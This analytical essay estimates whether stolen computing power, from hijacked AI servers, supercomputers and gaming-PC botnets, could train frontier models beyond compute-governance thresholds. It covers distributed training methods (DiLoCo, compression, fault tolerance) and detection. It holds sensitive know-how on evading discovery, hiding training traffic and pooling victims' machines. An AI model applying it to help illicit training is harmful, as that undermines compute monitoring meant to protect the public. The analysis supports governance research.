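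A thief would also lack Anthropic's methods. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms rather than more compute, and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Anthropic could train a better model with 10^26 FLOP than a gang working from published papers could.

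backslashN thinks the disclosure is very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The example is Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances during a pause. That was supposed to be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need much less compute than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier and so the pause could not last as long.

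Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and estimates that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to reproduce Claude Fable 5.0, and more for its successors. That seems right, and it is reassuring about thieves, since 29,000 H100s is far more than any known theft. But McCandlish also says that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, presumably because the OpenAI models responsible were trained with less compute. If models below that level can already break into a company, some dangerous abilities need less compute than matching the frontier does.

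Publishing the algorithms, as Plan A requires, would help a hijacker more than it would help most people. A hijacker can use only the hardware that victims own, so better algorithms are one of the few ways to get more out of it, whereas a large company can also buy more chips.

### A hypothetical fleet of 2,300 A100s

Nobody knows how many AI chips the exposed Ray servers contain, but it is possible to see what a generous guess would imply. Suppose that attackers took over 1% of the 230,000 servers and that each of those had one A100. Both numbers are invented. The fleet would have 2,300 A100s, or about 725 H100-equivalents, and in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it would perform

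2,300 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That total, 2.5 × 10^24 operations, is an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-4, a quarter of the EU's threshold and 2.5% of 10^26. It would be 2.5 times the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The calculation also assumes that chips scattered around the world could work together as efficiently as chips in one building, which they can't.

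At the prices Oligo gives, renting 2,300 A100s would cost $60 million to $80 million a year, at least 15 times as much as the largest cluster in its report. One A100 per server is therefore already a high guess for attackers who were content with eight processor cores. Eight A100s per server would raise the total eightfold, to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-4. But that hardware would rent for about half a billion dollars a year, and the attackers would have to hold it for 100 days without being removed by any of its 2,300 owners.

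The same calculation works for the other cases. Each row assumes the thief controlled the whole fleet for 100 days, which is more than anyone has shown.

| Fleet and assumption | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| All of ARCHER | 5 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster, with 150 A100s | 47 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| All of Piz Daint | 107 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| All 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers, with an A100 each | 315 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
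| 1% of exposed Ray servers, with an A100 each | 725 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| All 3,400 PoeLLM victims, with an A100 each | 1,070 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

None of the fleets reaches 10^25 FLOP. The PoeLLM row is the highest only because its assumption is the least realistic, as many of those servers needed no AI chip. The rows for ARCHER, Piz Daint and the Ray cluster are based on real hardware or prices rather than a guess about A100s, and all are below 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

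Even the hypothetical fleets are tiny by industry standards. The 725 H100-equivalents in the Ray example would be one in 22,000 of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these, and Google, Meta and everyone else had the rest.

### Thefts that nobody reported

The public record includes only thefts that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Researchers found some large ones almost by accident. Black Lotus Labs first found PoeLLM in June 2026 while investigating a flaw in an unrelated product, after the malware had been spreading for about two months. Oligo found ShadowRay 2.0 after noticing that some of its customers used Ray. A university or company that finds an intruder on its machines also has little to gain from announcing it.

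The true amount of stolen computing power is therefore higher than the recorded amount, perhaps much higher, and the unrecorded cases probably differ from the known ones. Miners are fairly easy to recognise because they use well-known software and send their results to well-known services. These campaigns also drew attention by using each victim to find the next. A state that wanted to train a model would have no reason to mine or to spread this way. None of the investigators reported finding a model being trained on a hijacked machine, but such a job could look like the cluster's normal work.

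Some errors instead inflate the number of machines, and correcting them would make the known fleets even smaller. Counts of exposed servers include decoys, and security companies have a commercial interest in large numbers. PoeLLM's 3,400 is a running total since April, so the operator may never have held that many servers at once.

To reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a thief would need 9,300 A100s, about 60 times the most that Oligo's largest cluster can have contained. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 600 times that maximum. Ordinary criminals seem unlikely to be holding that much hardware undetected in small pieces, since every additional victim is another chance of discovery.

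A thief who broke into one very large AI data centre could get enough computing power without needing thousands of victims. The 29,000 H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP are about one in 550 of the world's stock, and the biggest AI companies have many times that number. There is no public record of such a theft, which is fairly good evidence that none has lasted long, because a company that lost 29,000 chips for 100 days would find its own training stopped or badly delayed. A thief who took a tenth of a large cluster might go unnoticed for longer, and 2,900 H100s would be enough for 10^25 FLOP.

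## Whether scattered stolen machines can train one model

A thief who cannot take over one very large data centre has to pool machines from many smaller break-ins, possibly on different continents. Several groups have trained language models on computers scattered like this and connected only by the internet, but the owners of those computers had agreed to take part.

### Why training needs fast links

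At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to improve the model's predictions. When several sites share the work, each holds a copy of the model and handles part of the batch. The sites must then average their gradients before the next step, or the copies would drift apart. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so at every step the sites exchange as much data as the model itself contains.

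Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home internet connections. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 235,000 steps. Suppose each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits, and each site sends and receives the full set at 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for consumers. One exchange then takes

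2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 ÷ (6 × 10^7) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days, and 235,000 exchanges take about 5,000 years. At 400 gigabits per second, which Rahman describes as standard in modern data centres, one exchange would take less than two minutes, and a large cluster has many such links working at once.

### How low-communication training works

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and works alone for long stretches. One round goes as follows:

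1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. Researchers call the difference, Δ, a pseudo-gradient, because it plays the part of a gradient but sums up many steps.
3. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
4. They all update the shared model to θ − α × (average Δ), where α sets the size of the update, and begin again from there.

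According to Epoch AI, the DeepMind researchers could set H as high as 500 with only a small loss in quality.

Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. To avoid losing the rest, each site kept a running total of what it had not sent and added 95% of it to the next pseudo-gradient before choosing the largest numbers again. This technique, called error feedback, means that small adjustments in the same direction can add up until they are large enough to send.

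Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, so together the two savings cut communication by a factor of about 4,400. That would reduce Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to a little over one year. This is a rough result because each site in their scheme also downloads everyone else's updates. A later version of DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so much of the remaining communication no longer delays training.

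All this assumes that each site has enough memory for the whole model. Where it doesn't, several machines can each hold a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and the corrections come back in the opposite order. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that this becomes more practical as models grow, because widening the layers increases the computation much faster than it increases the data that machines pass on.

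The intermediate results are still large. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that one 4,096-token passage would produce 671 megabits at each handover in their 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. They designed the model so that its machines could send a hundredth of this and reconstruct the rest exactly.

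### What people have trained this way

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Machines at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in all |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 contributing sites, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | About 60 volunteers' machines and 44 of the organiser's |

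INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about eight minutes. For Covenant-72B, a model seven times the size, Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training followed by a 70-second exchange. That exchange time doesn't fit their stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second, at which one site's compressed update, about 16 gigabits, would take nearly two and a half minutes to send. The connections were probably several times faster than that limit, so the run is weaker evidence than it seems that home internet is fast enough.

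Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. In May 2026, Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Each site had at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips a generation newer than the H100, rather than gaming cards. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, which is more computing power than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow anyone to hold unregistered.

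INTELLECT-2 used scattered machines for reinforcement learning. More than 800 nodes (separate machines or groups of machines) produced attempts at the practice tasks, while others used the results to improve the model. This suits slow connections because a node can produce attempts on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The nodes that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But Prime Intellect started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than that model. They are unsure whether scattered training was the cause.

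Pluralis-8B is the closest of these to a stolen fleet. Volunteers supplied a changing mixture of mostly consumer graphics cards, and the model learned almost as well as one that the organiser, Pluralis Research, trained on a conventional cluster for comparison. For each unit of chip speed, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s would have. But its chips had a combined peak speed of only about 40 H100s, slightly below the upper bound for the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster. In 40 days they performed less than a third of 10^23 FLOP.

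### How far the methods might scale

Rahman's simulator estimates what a developer could do with many more machines. The developer buys hardware and spreads it over nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents, with connections of 100 megabits per second. The simulator converts the raw training compute into the amount that a single cluster would need for the same result:

**C_local = C_throughput × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act**

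- η_H is the loss from working alone for H steps. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log10(H), where α is smaller for larger models. A 250-billion-parameter model with H = 50 keeps about 91% of its compute.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates. Rahman sets it at 99% for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have learned different things from different data. It is usually the most important factor, ranging from 15% to 90%.
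- η_act is the loss from compressing intermediate results when several nodes share one copy of the model. Otherwise it equals 1.

Another factor, χ, accounts for limited memory, which tends to make a large network of small nodes train too small a model on too much text. A better-proportioned model could reach the same quality with less compute. Multiplying C_local by χ gives the quality-adjusted compute in the last column of this table.

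| Target (C_local) | Cheapest hardware | Cost | η | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 nodes of 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 nodes of 16 GH200s | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 nodes of 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The GH200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the developer would need about 75,000 H100s, and the resulting model would be about as good as a well-proportioned model trained with GPT-4's compute. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for modest imbalances, since developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheap to run. But the imbalance in the 10^26 case is large, because the model trains on 51 times as much text as the ideal proportions call for.

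These runs last up to 740 days. Rahman derives this limit from the idea that an overlong run loses to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty has slowed these to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months, so a thief now would need more than five times as many machines to do the same amount of computation in time. Rahman argues that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. That can't be true of the cheapest configurations, which only just reach them in 740 days.

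Rahman acknowledges that the estimates rely on extrapolation. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Where evidence is lacking, Rahman usually assumes worse performance, and Covenant-72B, which used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, did better than several of the original assumptions. But Rahman also assumes that the developer has plenty of good training data and that all the nodes finish on time. Rahman is confident that scattered training can cross the thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

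Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. It expected that developers could train a frontier-sized model over the internet by combining existing methods, but it thought no such network was likely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest internet-based runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thought such growth could continue for three to six years, judging by Folding@home and the Bitcoin network.

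Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models implies a smaller gap, since Covenant-72B's training compute was within a factor of about 200 of most of them. Closing that gap would still take a great many more chips.

### Losing machines and replacing them

Rahman considers a developer who owns the machines, while Epoch AI considers networks that borrow them. Epoch AI mainly doubts that enough owners will lend their chips, but a thief doesn't need their consent. Theft also weakens some of the countermeasures Rahman recommends. Whistleblower rewards rely on the people who install and maintain hundreds of sites, and financial investigators can look for the purchases, but a thief uses machines that the victims have already bought and installed. However, any victim who discovered the training would stop it.

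Researchers have made much progress on the problem of losing machines during training. In ordinary training, one failed chip can halt the whole run. Ryabinin and colleagues instead send work through temporary chains of machines, and rearrange the chains when a machine drops out. They tested this on preemptible cloud servers, which customers rent cheaply because the provider can take them back at any moment. These servers are probably the closest lawful equivalent to stolen machines.

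Machines left the Pluralis-8B training run 607 times, about once every 80 minutes. About 61 volunteers' machines were connected at a time, and the average stay was about three and a half days. Many left at once about two-thirds of the way through the run. The model's error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps, or days of training.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested a system that tolerates much more frequent failures. Groups of chips train independently and send updates to a central synchroniser, which waits briefly for late updates but can proceed with an update from just one group. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop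 failed chips and continue. A five-billion-parameter model scored about the same on tests with either method.

A thief with 1,000 machines that each lasted a week would lose only about one every ten minutes. But the simulated chips came back after a delay, while a stolen machine may never come back once its owner removes the intruder. The thief would then have to find another.

A replacement also takes time to become useful. In Pluralis-8B, a volunteer's machine usually spent its first 500 steps catching up with changes to the model before its work counted. At the run's average pace, that took eight hours, about a tenth of the average stay, so most of a volunteer's time was still useful. A stolen machine that its owner recovered within eight hours would have contributed nothing. The 22-hour connection that Lumelsky and Elbaz recorded in ShadowRay 2.0 would have left 14 hours of useful work.

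The number of replacement machines needed is roughly the size of the fleet multiplied by the length of the run, divided by the average time the thief holds a machine. A run that needs 100 machines at any moment for 100 days would take about 330 further break-ins if each machine lasted a month, 1,400 if it lasted a week and 10,000 if it lasted a day. If one victim in a hundred discovered the intrusion and exposed the whole operation, the thief would have less than a 4% chance of completing 330 break-ins without being exposed, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of completing 1,400. The one-in-a-hundred rate is a guess, but even if the true rate were several times lower, the chance of success would still fall quickly as the number of break-ins grew.

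The thief needs a supply of machines that lasts for months, but does not have to hold any one machine that long. Pluralis saved a copy of its model every 500 steps, so if it had lost every machine, it would have lost less than a day's work. A thief who kept such copies somewhere safe could also restart from the latest one.

The supply of stolen machines could disappear suddenly. Douillard and colleagues simulated chips that failed at random, but thieves often enter many machines through the same flaw, so a software update or public warning may shut them out of most of those machines at once. Pluralis could replace lost volunteers because it had more applicants than places, whereas a thief would have no applicants waiting. Judging by internet addresses, 612 people tried to join Pluralis, and 404 of them were never admitted.

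Fault-tolerant systems also rely on some machines that rarely fail. The Google team ran its synchroniser on especially stable computers. Pluralis let only its own machines do the averaging, because a volunteer who left halfway through could spoil part of the result for everyone. Pluralis also supplied at least 30% of the network's computing power. A thief would need a few dependable machines too, and investigators who found them could disrupt the whole run.

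### Sharing machines with owners and rivals

Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argues that a model can train on computers that people are using for everyday tasks, as long as the network as a whole gets through enough work. Long works for Pluralis, which has an interest in the idea, but the point about speed is reasonable. Unlike volunteers, however, the owners of hijacked computers wouldn't know why their machines had slowed down, and might investigate.

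Training also takes up more of a machine than mining Monero does. A miner can use whatever processor time is free, while a training program has to keep its part of the model in memory. Pluralis required at least 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory. On a busy AI server, the owner's models are likely to need that space, so either the owner's work or the thief's may fail.

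The network traffic is also much heavier. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a volunteer's machine might have to send and receive 113 megabits per second at peak, or 1.2 terabytes a day if that rate were sustained. Rahman thinks internet providers would rarely recognise such traffic as training, since most of it is encrypted and the volume is not unusual. But the owner of a hijacked server knows what it is supposed to be doing and may see the extra data on a cloud bill.

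Rival intruders, like the gangs that shut down one another's miners in ShadowRay 2.0, would slow machines or knock them offline. The fault-tolerant methods can route work around those machines, as they do when machines are slow or missing for other reasons. They protect much less against sabotage, because an owner or rival who controls a machine could leave it in the network and have it send false updates.

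The organisers of Covenant-72B had to guard against this because they paid strangers to contribute. They tested samples of the updates to see whether each reduced the model's errors, and limited the effect of unusually large ones. On average, 24 sites submitted updates at each step, and 17 of those updates were used. A thief could run similar tests, but the tests take extra computation and must run on a trustworthy machine.

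### Mixed hardware, small nodes and exposure

Differences between chips are now a fairly minor problem. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest groups running nearly a fifth slower than the fastest, and the results were as good as when every group waited for the others. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated differences of up to ten to one between machines. But Pluralis turned away machines below its minimum, and many of the servers hijacked in ShadowRay 2.0 would not have met it.

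Small nodes are harder to use because they have less memory. Each of Rahman's nodes has at least 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, while a server with one A100 has 40 or 80. Splitting the model between machines reduces the memory each one needs, but the machines then have to communicate constantly. Rahman finds that the delay in a connection makes no significant difference to DiLoCo, because each update is so large that sending it takes far longer than the delay. Delay did limit the speed of Pluralis-8B, where every piece of work crossed the internet several times. The chips in the stages that volunteers served were busy only 42% to 50% of the time.

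A developer who buys hardware can also pay for a good connection, but a thief has to use whatever connection the victim has. In Rahman's simulations, cutting the speed from 100 megabits per second to 10 raises the number of nodes needed for a 10^25 FLOP run from 34 to 3,082 and the cost from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Instead of paying for the extra nodes, a thief would have to hijack them.

With DiLoCo, every victim's machine would also hold a complete copy of the thief's model, which investigators could study and test. If the model's layers were split between machines, each machine would hold only part of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops this into a way of training and running a model without anyone assembling all its parameters. The design is meant to let volunteers share ownership of a model, but it would also keep victims from getting a thief's complete model.

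A single stolen machine may hold clues to the rest of the network, because the machines have to find one another. Rahman makes this point about physical inspections, and advises authorities to act against all the suspected sites at once because a fault-tolerant run can survive losing them one at a time. Police and security companies would have the same reason to coordinate against a network of stolen machines.

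### A few large victims or many small ones

Low-communication training favours a thief with a few large clusters. Suppose one thief holds ten clusters for 100 days, each with 47 H100-equivalents, the most that the largest cluster in the ShadowRay 2.0 report can have had. Their raw total is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In Rahman's results, η is 60% for a network of seven nodes and 37% for one of 34, so 55% seems a fair guess for ten. That leaves about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B and just under the limit in the draft treaty's ban.

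The hypothetical fleet of 2,300 servers with one A100 each has more raw computing power, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period. But in Rahman's main results η falls to between 15% and 42% for networks of more than 30 nodes, which would reduce the total to between 4 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Servers with a single A100 would probably do worse, since Rahman's nodes are about 50 times as powerful.

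Stolen machines may be most useful to someone who already has a data centre. Douillard and colleagues tested what they call scavenging, in which four groups of chips are always available and up to twelve more join and leave. With all twelve joining at times, training took 38% less time for the same total compute, and the model was no worse. A state that added hijacked machines to its own in this way could lose every stolen chip and continue training, but it could also train the same model without them, only more slowly.

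## Gaming computers in botnets as a reserve of computing power

An ordinary home computer would add very little to a distributed training run, but a gaming computer has a graphics card that does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip. A good recent card peaks at about 80 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so twelve roughly match the peak of one H100. People own well over 100 million graphics cards, and criminals have infected home computers for decades. A botnet that gathered enough of these cards would have a lot of computing power in places where AI regulators would not look.

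### How many gaming cards there are

Market researchers estimate how many graphics cards manufacturers ship, but nobody counts the cards in use. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, estimates that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million desktop cards in the second quarter of 2026, up from the 8.1 million that TechPowerUp gives for the third quarter of 2024. Between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, they shipped about 100 million. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) notes that shipped cards may not have been sold yet, and many new cards replace old ones. But people often keep a card for five years or more, and the total excludes gaming laptops.

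Forecasts of the number in use vary widely. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, expected 152 million by 2029, but less than a year later expected 193 million by 2030. The number in use today is probably between 150 and 200 million.

Many of these cards are old or slow. Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. In November 2026 the most common card was Nvidia's RTX 5070, although HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives it a share of only 3.68%. That card peaks at about 62 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit mode that training normally requires. If the average card manages 40 trillion, which is a guess, 150 million of them have a combined peak speed of

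(1.5 × 10^8) × (4 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

That equals about 6 million H100s, or more than a third of the world's stock of AI chips. People's homes contain enough computing power to train a leading model. A botnet operator would need to infect only a small share of the cards, but would have to infect the right ones.

### What the largest botnets consist of

A botnet's published size is a poor measure of its computing power, partly because researchers count different things. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) counts 14,952 command servers, which send instructions to infected machines, but not the infected machines themselves. Other researchers count internet addresses or infected devices.

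Many of the biggest botnets contain no graphics cards. Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0 in July 2025, saying they had infected more than 10 million devices, including cheap television boxes. Raptor Train, a network of mostly routers, cameras and storage devices controlled by a Chinese company, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024, according to an advisory from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

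Black Lotus Labs describes a much smaller Chinese-linked botnet, JDY, which had just over 1,500 routers, cameras and similar devices in June 2026, more than twice as many as in January 2024. Its malware runs on the simple processors typical of such equipment, and The Hacker News reports that manufacturers no longer supported the vast majority of the devices. The operators used them to scan the internet for vulnerable systems, many of them on US military networks.

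Old routers suit this work because JDY's operators mainly need internet addresses. Scans that come from many ordinary American addresses are harder to block, and each one takes little processing power. Few people check their routers, too. Lawfare reports that Raptor Train operated from May 2020 to September 2024, and that the KV botnet, which once included JDY, ran for almost two years before anyone reported it. The owner of a hijacked gaming computer would probably notice much sooner, because its fans would run at full speed.

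These devices have some use for AI. SecurityWeek mentions experiments in which cheap television boxes ran capable models. But running a small trained model is far easier than training one, and a thousand such boxes would contribute less to training than a few good graphics cards.

In May 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a botnet of Windows computers that it linked to 19 million internet addresses. The number of computers was probably much lower, since a home connection can change its address many times and the count covered several years. Most of the computers would also have had only the modest graphics built into their main processor. Peddie, in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, expects 12% of PCs to have a separate graphics chip over the next five years. If each address were a different computer, 12% of 911 S5 would be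 2.3 million machines. Because there were probably far fewer computers than addresses, the number with a separate graphics chip may have been in the hundreds of thousands.

Criminals can also target gamers directly. In 2021 the security company Avast described Crackonosh, malware hidden in pirated copies of popular games, which had infected more than 222,000 computers. Many of those presumably had gaming cards, but Avast did not count them, and Crackonosh used the main processor to mine Monero. There seems to be no published count of infected machines with gaming cards for any botnet. Gaming cards could mine Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, until it stopped using mining in September 2022, so criminals now have less reason to look for such cards.

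WebProNews said in June 2026 that Chinese-linked hackers were using a botnet to train AI, but it seems to have mixed up the JDY report with OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which appeared the same day. *Chinese agents caught rebuilding botnets and stirring pot AI datacenter debate* (Lyons, 2026) covers both reports and describes only scanning and a propaganda campaign about data centres.

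There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone training an AI model on a botnet. Researchers who find a botnet usually analyse its malware, as Black Lotus Labs did with JDY, and would probably recognise a training program if they found one. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore somewhat better evidence that nobody is training on botnets than that nobody is secretly training in other people's data centres, where a thief's training can look like the owner's.

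### Folding@home as a measure of pooled home computing

Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the best real measure of what home computers can do together. At its peak in the spring of 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could perform

(2.43 × 10^18) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-4.

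A botnet with the same hardware would do much worse than Folding@home. Folding@home's members volunteered, many of them to help with coronavirus research, so they left their computers on and put up with the noise. Even so, the project did not stay at its peak for long. Each computer also worked independently on its own piece of a simulation and sent back the result, so a slow connection or a lost machine had little effect on the rest.

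Epoch AI's calculation also assumes that every machine works at the full rate, day and night, for 100 days. If the machines worked eight hours a day and achieved 20% of that rate, the total would fall to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth as much.

On the other hand, cards are much faster now. Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs all dated from 2020 or earlier. The same number of cards at 80 trillion FLOP per second each would have about nine times the speed the whole project reached.

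### A hypothetical botnet of 100,000 gaming computers

Suppose that a thief controls 100,000 computers, each with a card that peaks at 80 trillion FLOP per second, and uses them for eight hours a day at 20% utilisation. Eight hours a day for 100 days is 2.88 million seconds, so the botnet would perform

100,000 × (8 × 10^13) × 0.2 × (2.88 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is nearly a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, a little under half of the EU's threshold, and more than four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Averaged over a day, the botnet would do as much work as about 1,350 H100s in a well-run data centre. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that Templar, the largest active network of willing contributors, was running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The botnet would average about 60% of that.

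Eight hours a day is probably an overestimate. Steam's record for users online at once is 42 million, as GamesMarket reports from Valve's own figures. Valve last published a monthly total in 2021, which DemandSage gives as 132 million. So even at the peak, less than a third of users were online, and the share was lower still if the monthly total has grown since. Some of those users were also playing games, with a peak of 13.9 million according to gamedevreports in *Valve*, and a training program that competed with a game for the graphics card would make the game stutter.

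The thief could wait until the owner stopped playing, but the computer would then get hot and noisy while apparently idle. Running a card like the RTX 5070 at its maximum of 250 watts for eight hours a day would add 200 kilowatt-hours to the household's electricity use over 100 days.

The assumption that every machine has a good card matters even more. If only 12% of infected PCs had one, the thief would need the following numbers:

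| Training compute in 100 days | Gaming cards | PCs to infect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 22,000 | 180,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 220,000 | 1.8 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 million | 18 million |

These figures are too low for ordinary PCs, since many separate graphics cards are much slower than 80 trillion FLOP per second. Someone who spread malware through pirated games might do better than 12%. But to reach 10^26 FLOP, about the amount used for the most demanding 2026 Claude model in Kaplan's disclosure, the thief would need to have almost as many computers infected at the same time as 911 S5 had addresses over its lifetime.

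These figures leave out the losses from spreading training across many machines. Epoch AI cites experiments with DiLoCo in which going from one node to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a single cluster to reach the same quality, and 100,000 would need about nine times. The botnet's 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a single cluster, roughly the compute used to train Covenant-72B. However, extending a trend from eight nodes to 100,000 is little more than a guess, and the estimate assumes that every node can hold a complete copy of the model.

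### Why a gaming card can train only a small model

A gaming card can't hold a complete copy of a large model during training, because training takes much more memory than the model's parameters alone. In a standard set-up, each parameter needs 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter at 16-bit precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that tiny adjustments are not lost to rounding
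- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the training program uses to set the size of each adjustment

A card with 16 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold the training state of a model with at most 1 billion parameters. In practice the limit is lower, because the card must also hold intermediate results and whatever is on the owner's screen. The table repeats this calculation for the most common memory sizes and lists their shares in the November survey, as reported by HardverFokusz.hu.

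| Card memory | Share of surveyed computers | Largest model in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 0.5 billion parameters |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 0.75 billion |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 1 billion |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 1.5 billion |

The shares are approximate. In July 2026 the survey had put 16-gigabyte cards at 25.9%, which HotHardware suspected was too high because it seemed to include built-in graphics that borrow main memory. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, says the large swings in November look like a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. Neither problem affects the conclusion much, since even 24-gigabyte cards can train only a very small model.

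With models this small, most of the botnet's computing power would go to waste. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

To use up 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP on a model with 1 billion parameters, the thief would need about 770 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A more realistic 10 trillion tokens, already a lot for such a small model, would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Eighteen H100s, which would fit in three ordinary AI servers, could do that in 100 days. A thief restricted to models that fit on one gaming card would therefore do better to break into three such servers than to infect gaming computers in 100,000 homes.

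Internet speed matters less for a model of this size. A full exchange of updates for a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 18 minutes over the 60-megabit connection that Epoch AI treats as typical. That is tolerable if the machines exchange updates only every few hundred steps.

A thief could fit a somewhat larger model by storing the two running averages in one byte each instead of four. That would cut the total to 10 bytes per parameter, enough for 1.6 billion parameters on a 16-gigabyte card. Moving part of the training state to the computer's main memory would free more room, but the card would spend more time waiting for data.

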